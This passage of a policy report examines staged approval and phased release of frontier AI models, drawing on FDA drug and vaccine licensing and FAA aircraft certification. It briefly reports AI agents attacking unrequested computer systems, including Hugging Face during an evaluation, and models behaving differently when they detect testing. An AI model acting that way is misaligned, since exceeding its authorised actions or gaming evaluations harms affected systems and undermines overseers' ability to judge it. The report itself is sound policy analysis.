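# Staged approval and phased release of frontier AI under competition

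## What staged release means and why competition makes it hard

Staged release means making a new technology available in steps, where each step depends on what the earlier ones revealed. Medicines, aircraft and cars already go through some version of this process. In AI, it applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A single frontier model can write software, answer a medical question and plan a laboratory experiment, so a regulator cannot test it against one intended use. Frontier models also keep getting more capable. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scores about 126, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

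People have proposed slowing AI down since at least 2023, but the question became urgent in 2026. That September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. That year, developers also held back, restricted or withdrew some of their strongest models.

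### The steps in a model's life

A model goes through up to five steps, and a rule can place a gate before any of them. The developer may not pass a gate until it has met stated conditions.

Training comes first. The developer trains the model on a very large amount of data over weeks or months (pretraining), then trains it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. At this stage, a government can require a risk assessment before the training run starts or limit the computing power (compute) it uses.

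In the next stage, internal deployment, the company's own staff use the model, often to write code and run experiments for its successor. Harm can already occur at this stage, even though outsiders may not know the model exists. The commentator Mowshowitz describes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* (August 2026) how OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation that involved no customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes that the law require companies to complete a risk assessment each time they start training a new frontier model or deploying it internally, and that it allow the government to block either step as well as a commercial release. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports both the assessments and the blocking power on behalf of the AI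 Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, though he expects contested judgment calls over what to block.

Under limited release, only named or vetted users get access, such as security teams looking for flaws in their own software. General release opens the model to any customer. In both cases the developer keeps control of the model, so it can still tighten a safeguard, cut off a user or take the model offline.

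Some developers go further and publish the weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for the British government. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* distinguishes closed-weight models, which the public can reach only through interfaces the developer runs, from open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Nobody can recall the downloaded copies. Developers can make a model generally available before they publish its weights. According to UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. An approval gate between release and publication would have been the last one able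 to prevent the model from spreading irreversibly.

The steps and their order can vary. Many models never have a limited release, and developers have so far kept the weights of the most capable models private. One proposal in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, would limit companies to older models for AI research. This would probably reverse two of the steps, because the public would get a new model before the company's own researchers could use it for AI research.

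### Slowing the spread or slowing the growth

A rule can slow the spread of a finished model to users, or it can slow the growth of AI capability. A rule that does one usually doesn't do the other, though people often talk as if it did.

Suppose a law forbids general release until an outside evaluator has spent six months testing the model. The developer can still train on schedule, use the model internally from the first day, and build a stronger successor before the public gets access. The law delays release without slowing development, and it may even widen the gap between the models the company has and those outsiders can examine.

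A government could also stop frontier training while leaving existing models on sale. AI Futures Project suggests that the US government could require each frontier company to use a minimum share of its compute, such as 70 percent, to serve outside customers. At 100 percent, the company would have no compute left for training, apart from whatever engineers could still gain by making existing models run more efficiently. Customers would continue to use and pay for every model already on sale.

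Anthropic applied both kinds of restraint to itself in late 2026. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company had paused model launches and, separately, delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, noted that the training delay did not affect the availability of Anthropic's existing models. The delay may also have done little to slow capability growth. Research inside the company continued, and Lifland's group used its forecasting model to estimate that the six weeks would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. So a rule that delays training does not necessarily slow capability growth by the length of the delay, because the effect depends on what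 researchers are free to do in the meantime.

The separation has exceptions, and a drafter should know them:

- Some systems learn from use. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra gives self-driving cars and travel-booking agents as examples of products that have to meet real failures before they can improve. A slower release slows that learning too.
- Rivals learn from released models, by training their own on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation). AI Futures Project thinks much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms, so holding a model back can slow the followers as well.
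- Sales help to pay for the next training run.

The word "pacing" is used for both kinds of slowing, which causes some confusion. AI Futures Project uses it to mean controlling when AIs above a given capability level come into existence, including models that never leave the company. Amodei uses the word more loosely. He wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and third-party evaluators (testing organisations independent of the developer) to confirm that they have done so. He says explicitly that he does not mean a halt. He argues that the extra time is more useful now than in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control.

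### Permission and widening

Staged approval requires someone other than the developer to agree before each step, based on evidence from the previous one. In a phased rollout, the developer gives a growing set of users access to the model and decides at each stage whether to widen access, keep it the same or withdraw it.

Phased rollout and staged approval can each happen without the other. In a phased rollout, a developer might give 200 security firms access to a new model, extend access to its business customers a month later, and open the model to everyone after another wait, all without asking anyone's permission. Under staged approval, a regulator must sign off on training, then on internal deployment, then on sale, but the developer could still switch the model on for all its customers at once on the day of the last signature.

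A phased rollout run by the company and a regulator's approval before release each have a weakness that the other could repair. During a rollout, the company decides whether to wait another month, even though it loses money by waiting. A regulator approving a model before release has to judge the effects of mass use from laboratory tests, because nobody outside the company has used the model yet.

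### What waiting costs

A firm that delays a release loses sales, and some of the customers who sign with a rival in the meantime will not come back. The firm bears these losses alone, while everyone benefits from the added safety, including the rival's customers and people who never use AI. No one pays the firm for providing that benefit.

The gain can also disappear. If the worry is that criminals will use the model to break into hospital computers, and a month later a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, the criminals will use the rival's. The firm that waited has given up revenue to prevent a month of attacks. (This is less true of accidents. A developer that takes longer to check whether its own model is trustworthy lowers the chance of a disaster with that model, whatever its rivals do.)

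Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for about six months because it was unsure the model was safe. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude to the public the following March.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies in July 2026, asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing frontier AI development as a whole. It says that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

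Amodei thinks competition can also encourage safety, in what he calls a race to the top. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. He adds that this works best when the company setting the example is at the front of the field, and admits that being in front also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, responds that a company that races in order to set an example induces others to race as well, and the example may still be inadequate. The recruiting story seems plausible for practices that place little burden on the companies that copy them. A long delay is a greater burden, and Amodei does not rely on example there. He says that some of the coordination most useful for pacing faces legal obstacles and will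 need government support.

### How far ahead the leaders are

How long a firm can wait depends on its lead, meaning how far ahead of the next developer it is in capability, measured in time. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying on 30 November 2026 that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

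He has an interest in making six weeks sound like a sacrifice, but older scores from Epoch AI support what he says about the American firms. At the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.9. At 14 points a year, the four-point gap between Google and Anthropic equals about three and a half months of progress. The error ranges of those two scores overlap, so the real gap may be smaller.

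For the US and China there are more measurements, from Epoch AI, from AISI, from AI Futures Project and from CAISI, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation abbreviates its name. Some compare open-weight models with closed ones. That is a fair stand-in for China in 2026, since the leading open-weight models were Chinese: CAISI's review of GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, found it CAISI|

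 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, though behind the US frontier.

| Source and date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to December 2025 | Chinese models and the US frontier, general capability | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, general capability | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models, hacking tasks only | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
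| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models, general capability | 4 months on average |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | US and Chinese capability | 4 to 8 months |

Part of the spread in estimates comes from method. Models arrive in jumps, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, so a follower rarely matches an earlier leader's score exactly. An analyst has to pick the nearest leader above it, the nearest below it, or fit smooth lines to both, and each choice gives a different number of months. For example, Epoch AI's average gap for open-weight models was four months, or 8 points, but at 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months.

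Percentages are a worse measure of the gap because they are differences in score, which do not convert directly into time. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put the performance gap between the top US and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave around 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. I would not build a rule on these figures, even though they look like parity.

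All these comparisons also include only models that outsiders can test, so they understate the lead of a company that has finished a model but is holding it back.

The US lead also depends on what American companies do, because Chinese developers learn from their models. AI Futures Project estimates that if the US halted, China would need about a year to catch up, longer than the gap of 4 to 8 months alone suggests. This puts rough limits on how long a rule could make companies wait. One US company acting alone can wait a few weeks, perhaps two or three months, before a domestic rival passes it. If all the US companies waited together, AI Futures Project thinks they could gain at most a year or so, and that a longer wait would require an international agreement.

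## What drug licensing offers: evidence gathered in phases

A new drug spends about ten years in clinical development, while the US frontier AI companies could gain perhaps a year if they all waited together. Advocates of staged approval for AI still tend to start from medicines, because a drug maker normally learns from a few dozen people before it exposes hundreds, and from hundreds or thousands before it sells to millions. Opponents of AI approval also start from medicines, and they usually criticize the US system, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs.

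### From the first dose to the pharmacy

Before giving a new drug to anyone, a developer sends the FDA its animal data, details of how it makes the drug, and a plan for each study. According to FDA's *Step 3*, the agency's public guide to clinical research, a team of specialists then has 30 days to review the application. The team can impose a clinical hold, which delays or stops the study, if participants would face an unreasonable risk or the application contains too little information about the risks. Holds are rare, and more often the team sends comments and the trial goes ahead.

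Drugs are tested in humans in three phases. The federal regulation, eCFR's *Phases of an investigation*, defines each phase by what the developer should learn from it. The table below lists those questions alongside the FDA guide's typical numbers of participants and phase lengths. The last column comes from *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024), which analysed 10,954 programmes between 2014 and 2023, each testing one drug against one disease.

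| Step | Main question | Participants | Usual length | Programmes that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | How does the body handle the drug, and which side effects appear as the dose rises? | 20 to 100 | Several months | 47.3% |
| Phase 2 | Does it seem to work in people with the disease, and what are the common short-term risks? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | 28.0% |
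| Phase 3 | Do the benefits outweigh the risks in a larger group of patients? | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 55.0% |
| FDA review | Does the evidence justify selling the drug for this use? | No new ones | About 6 to 10 months after the FDA accepts the application | 91.8% |

Together these rates mean that 6.7 percent of the programmes entering phase 1 end in approval. The FDA's guide gives different rates for the individual phases (about 70, 33 and 25 to 30 percent), but they also multiply to 6 or 7 percent. Chancellor's figures are safer to use for any single phase, because the guide doesn't give the period or sample behind its own.

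On Chancellor's figures, of every 100 drug programmes, about 53 stop after phase 1, 34 after phase 2 and 6 after phase 3, and the FDA turns down fewer than one. Companies make nearly all the decisions to stop, based on their own results, sometimes because the drug doesn't work and sometimes because it wouldn't sell. They also stop sooner than they used to. The phase 1 pass rate fell from over 75 percent in 2006–08 to below 40 percent in 2021–23, which Chancellor attributes to companies looking for early signs of effectiveness in what used to be purely a safety test. Most of the effect of drug licensing comes from evidence that companies would not otherwise have had to produce, so someone designing an AI regulator should not judge it by how often it refuses.

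Drug licensing is also less strict than its reputation suggests. A company needs the FDA's outright permission at only two points, before the first human dose and before sale. The phases may overlap, one application can cover several of them, and the company doesn't need new approval to move from one to the next. It must still send the FDA new study plans and report serious side effects, and the FDA can halt the work.

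Clinical development took 10 years from start to finish in 2025, up from 8.9 in 2024, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). The longest typical phases in the FDA's guide add up to between six and seven years, so a good part of the decade is spent on other things, including the gaps between trials. Those gaps grew by three months in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). An AI rule could save a lot of time between tests without weakening any of them, for instance by having the evaluators ready before the model is.

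The FDA approves a drug for a stated use, although doctors may legally prescribe it for others. After approval, the maker must report serious and unexpected side effects within 15 days. The FDA can order more studies, add warnings to the label or withdraw the drug, and companies run phase 4 trials with several thousand patients. But AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?*, a memo from a meeting of drug and AI experts, notes that the agency's ability to act drops significantly once a drug is on sale.

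### Earlier access in exchange for later proof

Some patients can't wait ten years, and the FDA has several ways to let them have a drug sooner.

Accelerated approval began in 1992, after years of pressure from AIDS patients. It allows a company to show that its drug affects a surrogate endpoint, rather than that people live longer or feel better. A surrogate endpoint is a measure, such as tumour size or the amount of virus in the blood, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. In return, the company must normally run a further trial to confirm the benefit.

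Sometimes later trials don't confirm the early evidence. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a weekly hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth. In a trial of 463 women who had already had a premature baby, a little over a third of those on the drug gave birth early again, compared with more than half of those on a placebo. Fewer early births should mean healthier babies, but the trial was too small to establish that. In the confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women, reported in 2019, Makena neither reduced early births nor improved the babies' health. The FDA proposed withdrawing approval in 2020, but the manufacturer contested it, and Makena stayed approved until April 2023, twelve years after it went on sale and about four years after the trial failed.

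Makena's early approval helped to slow its confirmatory trial. American doctors already prescribed the injection, so few of their patients wanted to risk a placebo, and more than three-quarters of the women in the trial came from other countries. Makena's maker earned money for as long as the argument over the drug lasted. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a company have its confirmatory trial under way before it receives accelerated approval. An AI rule could go further and make an early permission expire on a fixed date unless the developer has delivered the missing evidence, so that the developer would lose money by being late.

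Emergency authorisation temporarily lowers the standard of proof. Under the criteria in FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2021), it must be reasonable to believe that the product may be effective, its known and potential benefits must outweigh its risks, and there must be no adequate approved alternative. For a vaccine that millions of healthy people would take, the FDA also wanted at least one well-designed phase 3 trial with clear and compelling results.

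Under restricted distribution, regulators approve a dangerous drug but limit who can handle it. The best-known example is thalidomide, which an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept off the US market in 1960 and 1961 because she found the safety evidence inadequate. In other countries it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. In 1998 the FDA approved it for a complication of leprosy, on condition that only registered doctors prescribed it, only registered pharmacies supplied it, and women who could become pregnant took regular pregnancy tests. The closest equivalent in AI is limited release, which developers have mostly treated as a stage on the way to general release. The thalidomide restrictions had no planned end, and some model capabilities may need similarly open-ended restrictions.

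### The vaccine race of 2020

Drug companies compete all the time, but governments don't usually race each other to approve a drug. In 2020 they did, and each had a reason to skip the last phase of trials.

China moved first, allowing its military to use a vaccine from the company CanSino from June, according to the review *Super-rapid race for saving lives by developing COVID-19 vaccines*. A wider emergency programme began on 22 July. By September the drug regulator had authorised three experimental vaccines for groups such as medical workers, border inspectors and soldiers while the final trials were still running, according to Caixin's *Experimental Covid-19 Vaccines Given to Hundreds of Thousands of Chinese* (2020). Eligibility then widened, and *A Chinese vaccine maker says it’s inoculated 1 million people* (McGregor, 2020) reported that nearly a million people had received the vaccines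 of the state-owned company Sinopharm by mid-November, 100,000 of them during a trade fair in Shanghai.

Russia went further and approved its Sputnik V vaccine on 11 August, before phase 3 had started, as *Current State of the First COVID-19 Vaccines* notes. The evidence came from two trials with 38 participants each, and other scientists could not read the results until three weeks after the announcement.

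In the US, companies and regulators also faced pressure from their own government, which had an election in November. On 8 September, the chief executives of nine vaccine makers, including Pfizer, Moderna, AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson, signed a joint pledge. Their main promise, set out in Pfizer's *Biopharma Leaders Unite To Stand With Science* (2020), was to apply for approval or emergency authorisation only after showing safety and efficacy in a phase 3 trial that met the requirements of regulators such as the FDA. Dyer described the pledge in *Covid-19* as a promise not to bow to political pressure.

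The pledge had no penalties and left it to the regulator to decide how long a company should follow its trial volunteers. This was probably a strength, because the nine firms did not have to negotiate a safety standard among themselves, and anyone could see whether one of them had broken the pledge. An obvious gap was that no Russian or Chinese company signed.

The FDA specified the length of follow-up on 6 October. It asked for a median of two months after the final dose, meaning that at least half of the vaccinated volunteers had been observed for that long. It also wanted at least five severe cases of COVID-19 in the placebo group, so that the trial could give some indication of protection against serious illness. Alabama Public Radio (2020) pointed out that this made authorisation before the election unlikely. The White House had reportedly been blocking the guidance, though two administration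 officials denied this. RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020) reports that the agency issued it hours after disclosing some of the same advice in briefing papers for an advisory meeting. The guidance was only a recommendation, but companies had good reason to follow it because the FDA could decline to authorise their vaccines.

Two of the FDA's vaccine officials, Krause and Gruber (2020), explained the two-month follow-up period in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*. They wrote that harmful reactions plausibly linked to a vaccine generally start within six weeks of the injection, so two months leaves time to see and examine them. It is also about the shortest period that could show protection starting to fade. They presented two months as a minimum. A full licence generally requires at least six months of safety follow-up, and the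 World Health Organization had proposed three months for its own emergency listing. RAPS reported that Sheldon Toubman, the advisory committee's consumer representative, asked at its meeting whether two months wasn't "a little short".

The trials were much larger than usual. Pfizer had randomly assigned 43,551 people to vaccine or placebo by 14 November, according to slides the FDA published. An ordinary phase 3 trial enrolls 300 to 3,000. The size let the company record enough infections in months instead of years. The efficacy result was based on 170 cases of COVID-19, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. The safety data covered about 38,000 participants with the required median of two months of follow-up, according to the FDA assessment quoted by Good Morning America.

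The two-month requirement added very little delay. Pfizer announced on 9 November that the vaccine worked and applied on 20 November, eleven days later, once it had the safety data. COVID-19 killed around 3,000 Americans a day the following January, or 33,000 over eleven days, so the delay mattered. But the wait probably caused only a fraction of that many deaths, because doses were scarce in the first months and the earliest ones could prevent only some deaths.

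Waiting for phase 3 at all caused a longer delay than the two months. Roughly 150,000 Americans died between the start of China's emergency programme in July and the FDA's authorisation of Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December. Again, the vaccine could have saved only some of them, since few doses existed before the winter. Still, the wait for phase 3 is a better reason to criticise the FDA's decision than the two months are.

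The wait gave the US reliable evidence about efficacy and common side effects, but only monitoring after release could find very rare ones. In April 2021, US officials paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after six cases of an unusual clotting disorder among nearly seven million recipients. A trial of 40,000 people would almost certainly have missed a risk that small, however long it ran.

Russia's gamble on Sputnik V succeeded, at least on efficacy. Interim phase 3 results from about 20,000 people later put the vaccine's protection against symptomatic illness at 91.6 percent. But a regulator can't know the result in advance, and in Chancellor's figures 45 percent of the programmes that reach phase 3 don't get through it.

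China's programme is the more useful warning for anyone planning a phased rollout. It reached a million people, more than twenty times as many as Pfizer's trial, and an official said that no severe adverse events had come to light. But without a comparison group, nobody could tell how well the vaccines worked, and an absence of reported harm is weak evidence of safety unless someone is looking for harm systematically. Sinopharm still needed its controlled trials in Egypt, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. It received conditional approval at home on 30 December, nearly three weeks after the FDA had authorised Pfizer's vaccine.

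The US kept its approval standard while rivals approved vaccines without meeting it. I would be careful about expecting the same in AI, because two conditions made this easier. First, no company could sell a vaccine in the US without the FDA's authorisation, so a Russian approval took no American customers away from Pfizer. Second, the US government had agreed in July to buy 100 million doses of Pfizer's vaccine for $1.95 billion if the FDA authorised it, so a few weeks' delay would not lose the company its first big customer. A developer that holds back an AI model has neither protection unless a government provides it.

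### The case against making people wait

The people who die because a good drug is late go mostly unnoticed, unlike the victims of a bad drug, so a regulator who wants to avoid blame will be too cautious. Critics call these deaths the "invisible graveyard".

Their standard example is beta blockers, which slow the heart and lower blood pressure. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an opinion piece, says the FDA approved the first one, propranolol, in 1968, three years after Europe had it, and didn't approve it for high blood pressure and angina (chest pain from poor blood supply to the heart) until 1978. It attributes thousands of deaths a year to this and related delays, and tens of thousands per decade to FDA delays in general.

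The piece responds to a suggestion by Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, that advanced models might have to be "proven safe" before release, like drugs. It argues that the problem would be worse with AI. Delaying a drug harms people with one disease, but delaying a general-purpose model could hold back the whole economy, because such a model can help with diagnosis, drug discovery, software security and much else. Models are also replaced within 10 to 15 months, while drugs take roughly 10 to 15 years to develop, so a six-month review would use up around half of a model's useful life. Large companies can also pay for lawyers and wait for approval, but start-ups and university laboratories can't.

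Ross Marchand of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a group that campaigns against regulation and public spending, adds some numbers in the Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026). The FDA approved 46 new drugs in 2025, about as many as ten years earlier, although the number of experimental drugs in testing has risen from around 11,000 before the pandemic to more than 14,000. He takes this as a sign of excessive caution. It is weak evidence for that, because over nine in ten of the applications that reach the FDA succeed. The drugs are mostly failing earlier, in the companies' own trials. (He could reply that the FDA decides how demanding those trials are, which is true.)

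The beta-blocker case is better, but its death counts are weakly supported. *An FDA for AI* attributes them only to "experts". The best-known decade-long estimate comes from a 1985 article by Dale Gieringer in the *Cato Journal*, which estimated that FDA delay caused between 21,000 and 120,000 deaths per decade, a sixfold range. Any such figure depends on assumptions about how many patients would have taken the drug, how soon, and how much it would have helped them. Propranolol was also on the US market from 1968, so doctors could already prescribe it for high blood pressure while the FDA was deciding whether to approve that use, and the count depends heavily on how many did.

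The pharmacologist William Wardell, who did much to popularise the idea of a "drug lag", estimated that practolol, another beta blocker, could save 10,000 American lives a year. But in Britain, where the drug was available, its manufacturer withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s because it damaged patients' eyes, skin and abdominal lining. Judging a regulator requires counting the harmful drugs it kept out, such as thalidomide, as well as the good ones it delayed. I think the delay to beta blockers probably led to deaths, perhaps many, but nobody has shown the net effect of the FDA's caution.

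Some people can also get the product while others wait. Trial volunteers receive it years before approval, and seriously ill patients who can't join a trial can sometimes get it through what the FDA calls expanded access. Early access came too late for many people with AIDS, and in 1988 more than 1,000 patients and activists protested outside the FDA. The same idea is easy to apply to AI, and *An FDA for AI* accepts that cybersecurity defenders should get powerful models early.

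The extension to AI is also weak because a patient with an untreatable disease has nothing until the drug arrives, whereas someone waiting for a new model still has the last one. If every model reached the public three months late and training carried on as before, users would stay three months behind but would not fall further behind with each release. That delay would do some harm, possibly serious harm to a hospital under attack, but much less than having no AI at all, which is what some of the rhetoric implies. The argument from free choice is also weaker for AI than for drugs, because a person offered an emergency vaccine gets a fact sheet and can refuse the vaccine, while a person whose hospital is hacked with somebody else's AI model has no such choice.

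### What carries over to AI

The idea that evidence should grow with exposure carries over well to AI, because a phased rollout already widens access in steps. The Chinese vaccine programme also suggests deciding beforehand what to record and keeping a comparison group. AI developers are well placed to keep a comparison group, because they control access and could randomly assign customers to the new model or the old one. The rarer the feared harm, the more customers a trial would need, and for the rarest harms no affordable trial would be large enough.

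The burden of proof carries over to AI too. A drug company has to show that its drug is safe and that it works, and pay for the trials, while the FDA doesn't have to prove harm to keep the drug off the market. AI Now Institute's memo argues that this requirement has taught the public a great deal about how drugs work, in an industry that was as opaque before the FDA existed as AI companies are now. The memo also explains why approval should come before the sale, when the company has the strongest reason to cooperate.

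AI has no agreed endpoint. Pfizer's trial counted infections, and 162 against 8 left little to argue about. No equivalent count can establish that a model is safe to release. A developer can measure how often a model helps with a forbidden request, but nobody wants to observe even one instance of the harms people worry about most, such as a major attack on infrastructure or a loss of control. Evaluators therefore have to rely on surrogates, and Makena shows that a plausible surrogate can mislead for years. Benefits are also hard to measure, because people don't agree on what a general-purpose model should be effective at. The memo concludes that FDA-style review suits particular applications better than the base models underneath them. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell have analysed how well such review fits AI at greater length.

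Unlike a drug, an AI system can also change substantially after approval. The pill sold in a pharmacy contains the same molecule as the one tested in the trial, and the FDA checks that the factory can keep making it. A developer can freeze a model's weights, but what the model can do also depends on its tools, instructions and safeguards, all of which may change within a week of approval. Some models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. An AI rule would therefore have to specify what the permission covers and which later changes send the developer back to an earlier stage.

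## What aircraft and vehicle rules offer: certificates, earned extensions and capped fleets

An airliner, unlike a pill, keeps changing after approval. Manufacturers develop new versions of the design, mechanics replace parts, and airlines fly it on routes nobody originally planned. Aviation regulators therefore approve the design, the factory, each aircraft and later changes separately. Car regulators now face a harder version of the problem, because a self-driving car can get new software every few weeks. AI regulators would face this problem too, and Amodei has called for an AI regulator modelled on aviation's.

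### How an aircraft gets and keeps its approval

In the US, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certifies an aircraft's design. It agrees with the manufacturer on which standards apply, and the manufacturer shows through calculations, ground tests and flight tests that the design meets them. If the FAA accepts the evidence, it issues a type certificate. The process usually takes five to nine years for an entirely new aircraft.

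Some standards are too strict to confirm by testing. A failure that would probably destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which in practice means about once in a billion flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would need more than 270 years to fly that many hours. Engineers therefore calculate the probability of such a failure from the failure rates of individual parts and assumptions about how pilots will react.

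A manufacturer with a type certificate still needs a production certificate before it can start selling copies. The FAA's *Production Certificates* explains that the agency first audits the factory's quality system. Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate. Under the regulations on eCFR, this certificate confirms that the aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. A manufacturer with a production certificate can get airworthiness certificates without proving the design again.

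Once an aircraft is in service, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or change every aircraft of that type. In a serious case, it can ground them all.

Aircraft design, manufacture and operation need separate approvals because a factory can build a good design badly and an airline can neglect a well-built aircraft. An AI rule that approved only the weights would miss mistakes in the safeguards and tools around them. A developer with a certificate for the model could still be required to show, for each way of offering it, that the safeguards running are the ones the evaluators tested.

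Manufacturers also keep changing designs after approval. According to the FAA's *Original Design Approval Process*, a major change goes through its own approval process, which ends in a supplemental or amended certificate. Reviewers can then concentrate on what is new, which saves years, but an old design can also change a great deal without anyone reviewing the whole of it again.

### ETOPS: distance earned by engine reliability

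If a twin-engine airliner loses an engine, it has to reach an airport on the other. US rules therefore kept such aircraft within 60 minutes of a suitable airport at their one-engine speed. This made many ocean routes longer or impossible. As engines improved, airlines pressed for exceptions, and the FAA granted them in steps through a programme called ETOPS (now short for extended operations).

FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), the rule that made the programme permanent, describes how the limits grew. The FAA allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977. In 1985 it set out a process for going to 120 minutes, because airlines wanted to fly from the US to Europe, and it allowed up to 15 percent more, or 138 minutes. The limit rose to 180 minutes in 1988, which opened most of the world to twin-engine aircraft. In 2000 the FAA allowed 207 minutes, but only in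 the North Pacific and only when weather or airport conditions ruled out a normal 180-minute flight. The 2007 rule created a general way to get approval beyond 180 minutes.

The FAA judges reliability by how often engines shut down in flight, across all aircraft worldwide with the same combination of airframe and engine. FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, the technical appendix to the rule, sets the limits in the table. An engine-hour is one engine running for one hour. The FAA approves the aircraft and the airline separately, so the last column shows what the airline needed.

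| Permitted time from an airport | Most shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | One shutdown every | Airline's own record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 20,000 engine-hours | 12 months with that aircraft and engine |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 50,000 engine-hours | 12 months at 120 minutes |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | 100,000 engine-hours | At least an existing 180-minute approval |

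A manufacturer whose aircraft only just met the 120-minute limit also had to list fixes that would bring the rate down to 0.02.

A rough calculation shows why the limits on engine shutdowns tighten. If one engine has stopped and the aircraft is diverting on the other engine, a rate of 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours gives a chance of about 10 in 100,000 that the second engine also stops during a two-hour diversion. The chance is about 6 in 100,000 at a rate of 0.02 over three hours, and 4 in 100,000 at 0.01 over four hours. So the permitted distance doubled while the risk on each diversion fell.

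The calculation assumes that the two engines fail independently. But a mechanic could make the same mistake on both, so ETOPS also restricts how airlines carry out the same maintenance on both engines. Copies of one AI model share the same flaws, so an AI rule can't assume that they fail independently either. A developer that uses one copy of a model to check another is relying on that assumption.

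ETOPS works partly because engine shutdowns, unlike crashes, happen often enough to measure, and they rarely kill anyone. The FAA normally wants 250,000 engine-hours of service before it judges a new combination of airframe and engine. At the highest shutdown rate allowed for 180-minute approval, that is about five shutdowns, enough for a rough estimate of the rate. The manufacturer also has to explain each shutdown and, where it can, fix the cause.

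The FAA can also reduce the permission. It monitors the worldwide rate, asks the manufacturers what they are doing if the rate rises above the target, and can withdraw an ETOPS approval by directive.

Airlines flew fewer than 1,000 ETOPS flights a month in 1985 and over 1,000 a day in 2004, while the engine shutdown rate fell to less than half its 1980s level. Engines would probably have improved anyway, but the programme gave every engine maker a commercial reason to reduce shutdowns, because a better record opened more routes to its customers. Competition therefore encouraged safety, which doesn't happen when the only reward for caution is being allowed to continue what you already do.

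A new aircraft has no service record, and an airline may not want to buy it for ocean routes until it has one. With the Boeing 777, the FAA introduced a second way to get approval, called early ETOPS. The manufacturer reviews the relevant problems on its previous aircraft and shows that it has fixed each one in the new design. It then runs long ground and flight tests, including maximum-length diversions with an engine off, and must track and resolve every fault it finds. The 777 received 180-minute approval in 1995, before it carried passengers.

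The FAA also allows a mixed method that needs only 15,000 engine-hours of service. At a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, an engine type would average 0.3 shutdowns in that time, so a clean record would show very little, and the FAA relies mainly on the design work and tests. AI developers would mostly need something like early ETOPS, because a model may be obsolete before it builds up a long record. For example, a developer could have to show that every serious failure found in its last model has a tested fix in the new one.

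### The Boeing 737 MAX

The same regulator approved the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in two crashes within five months.

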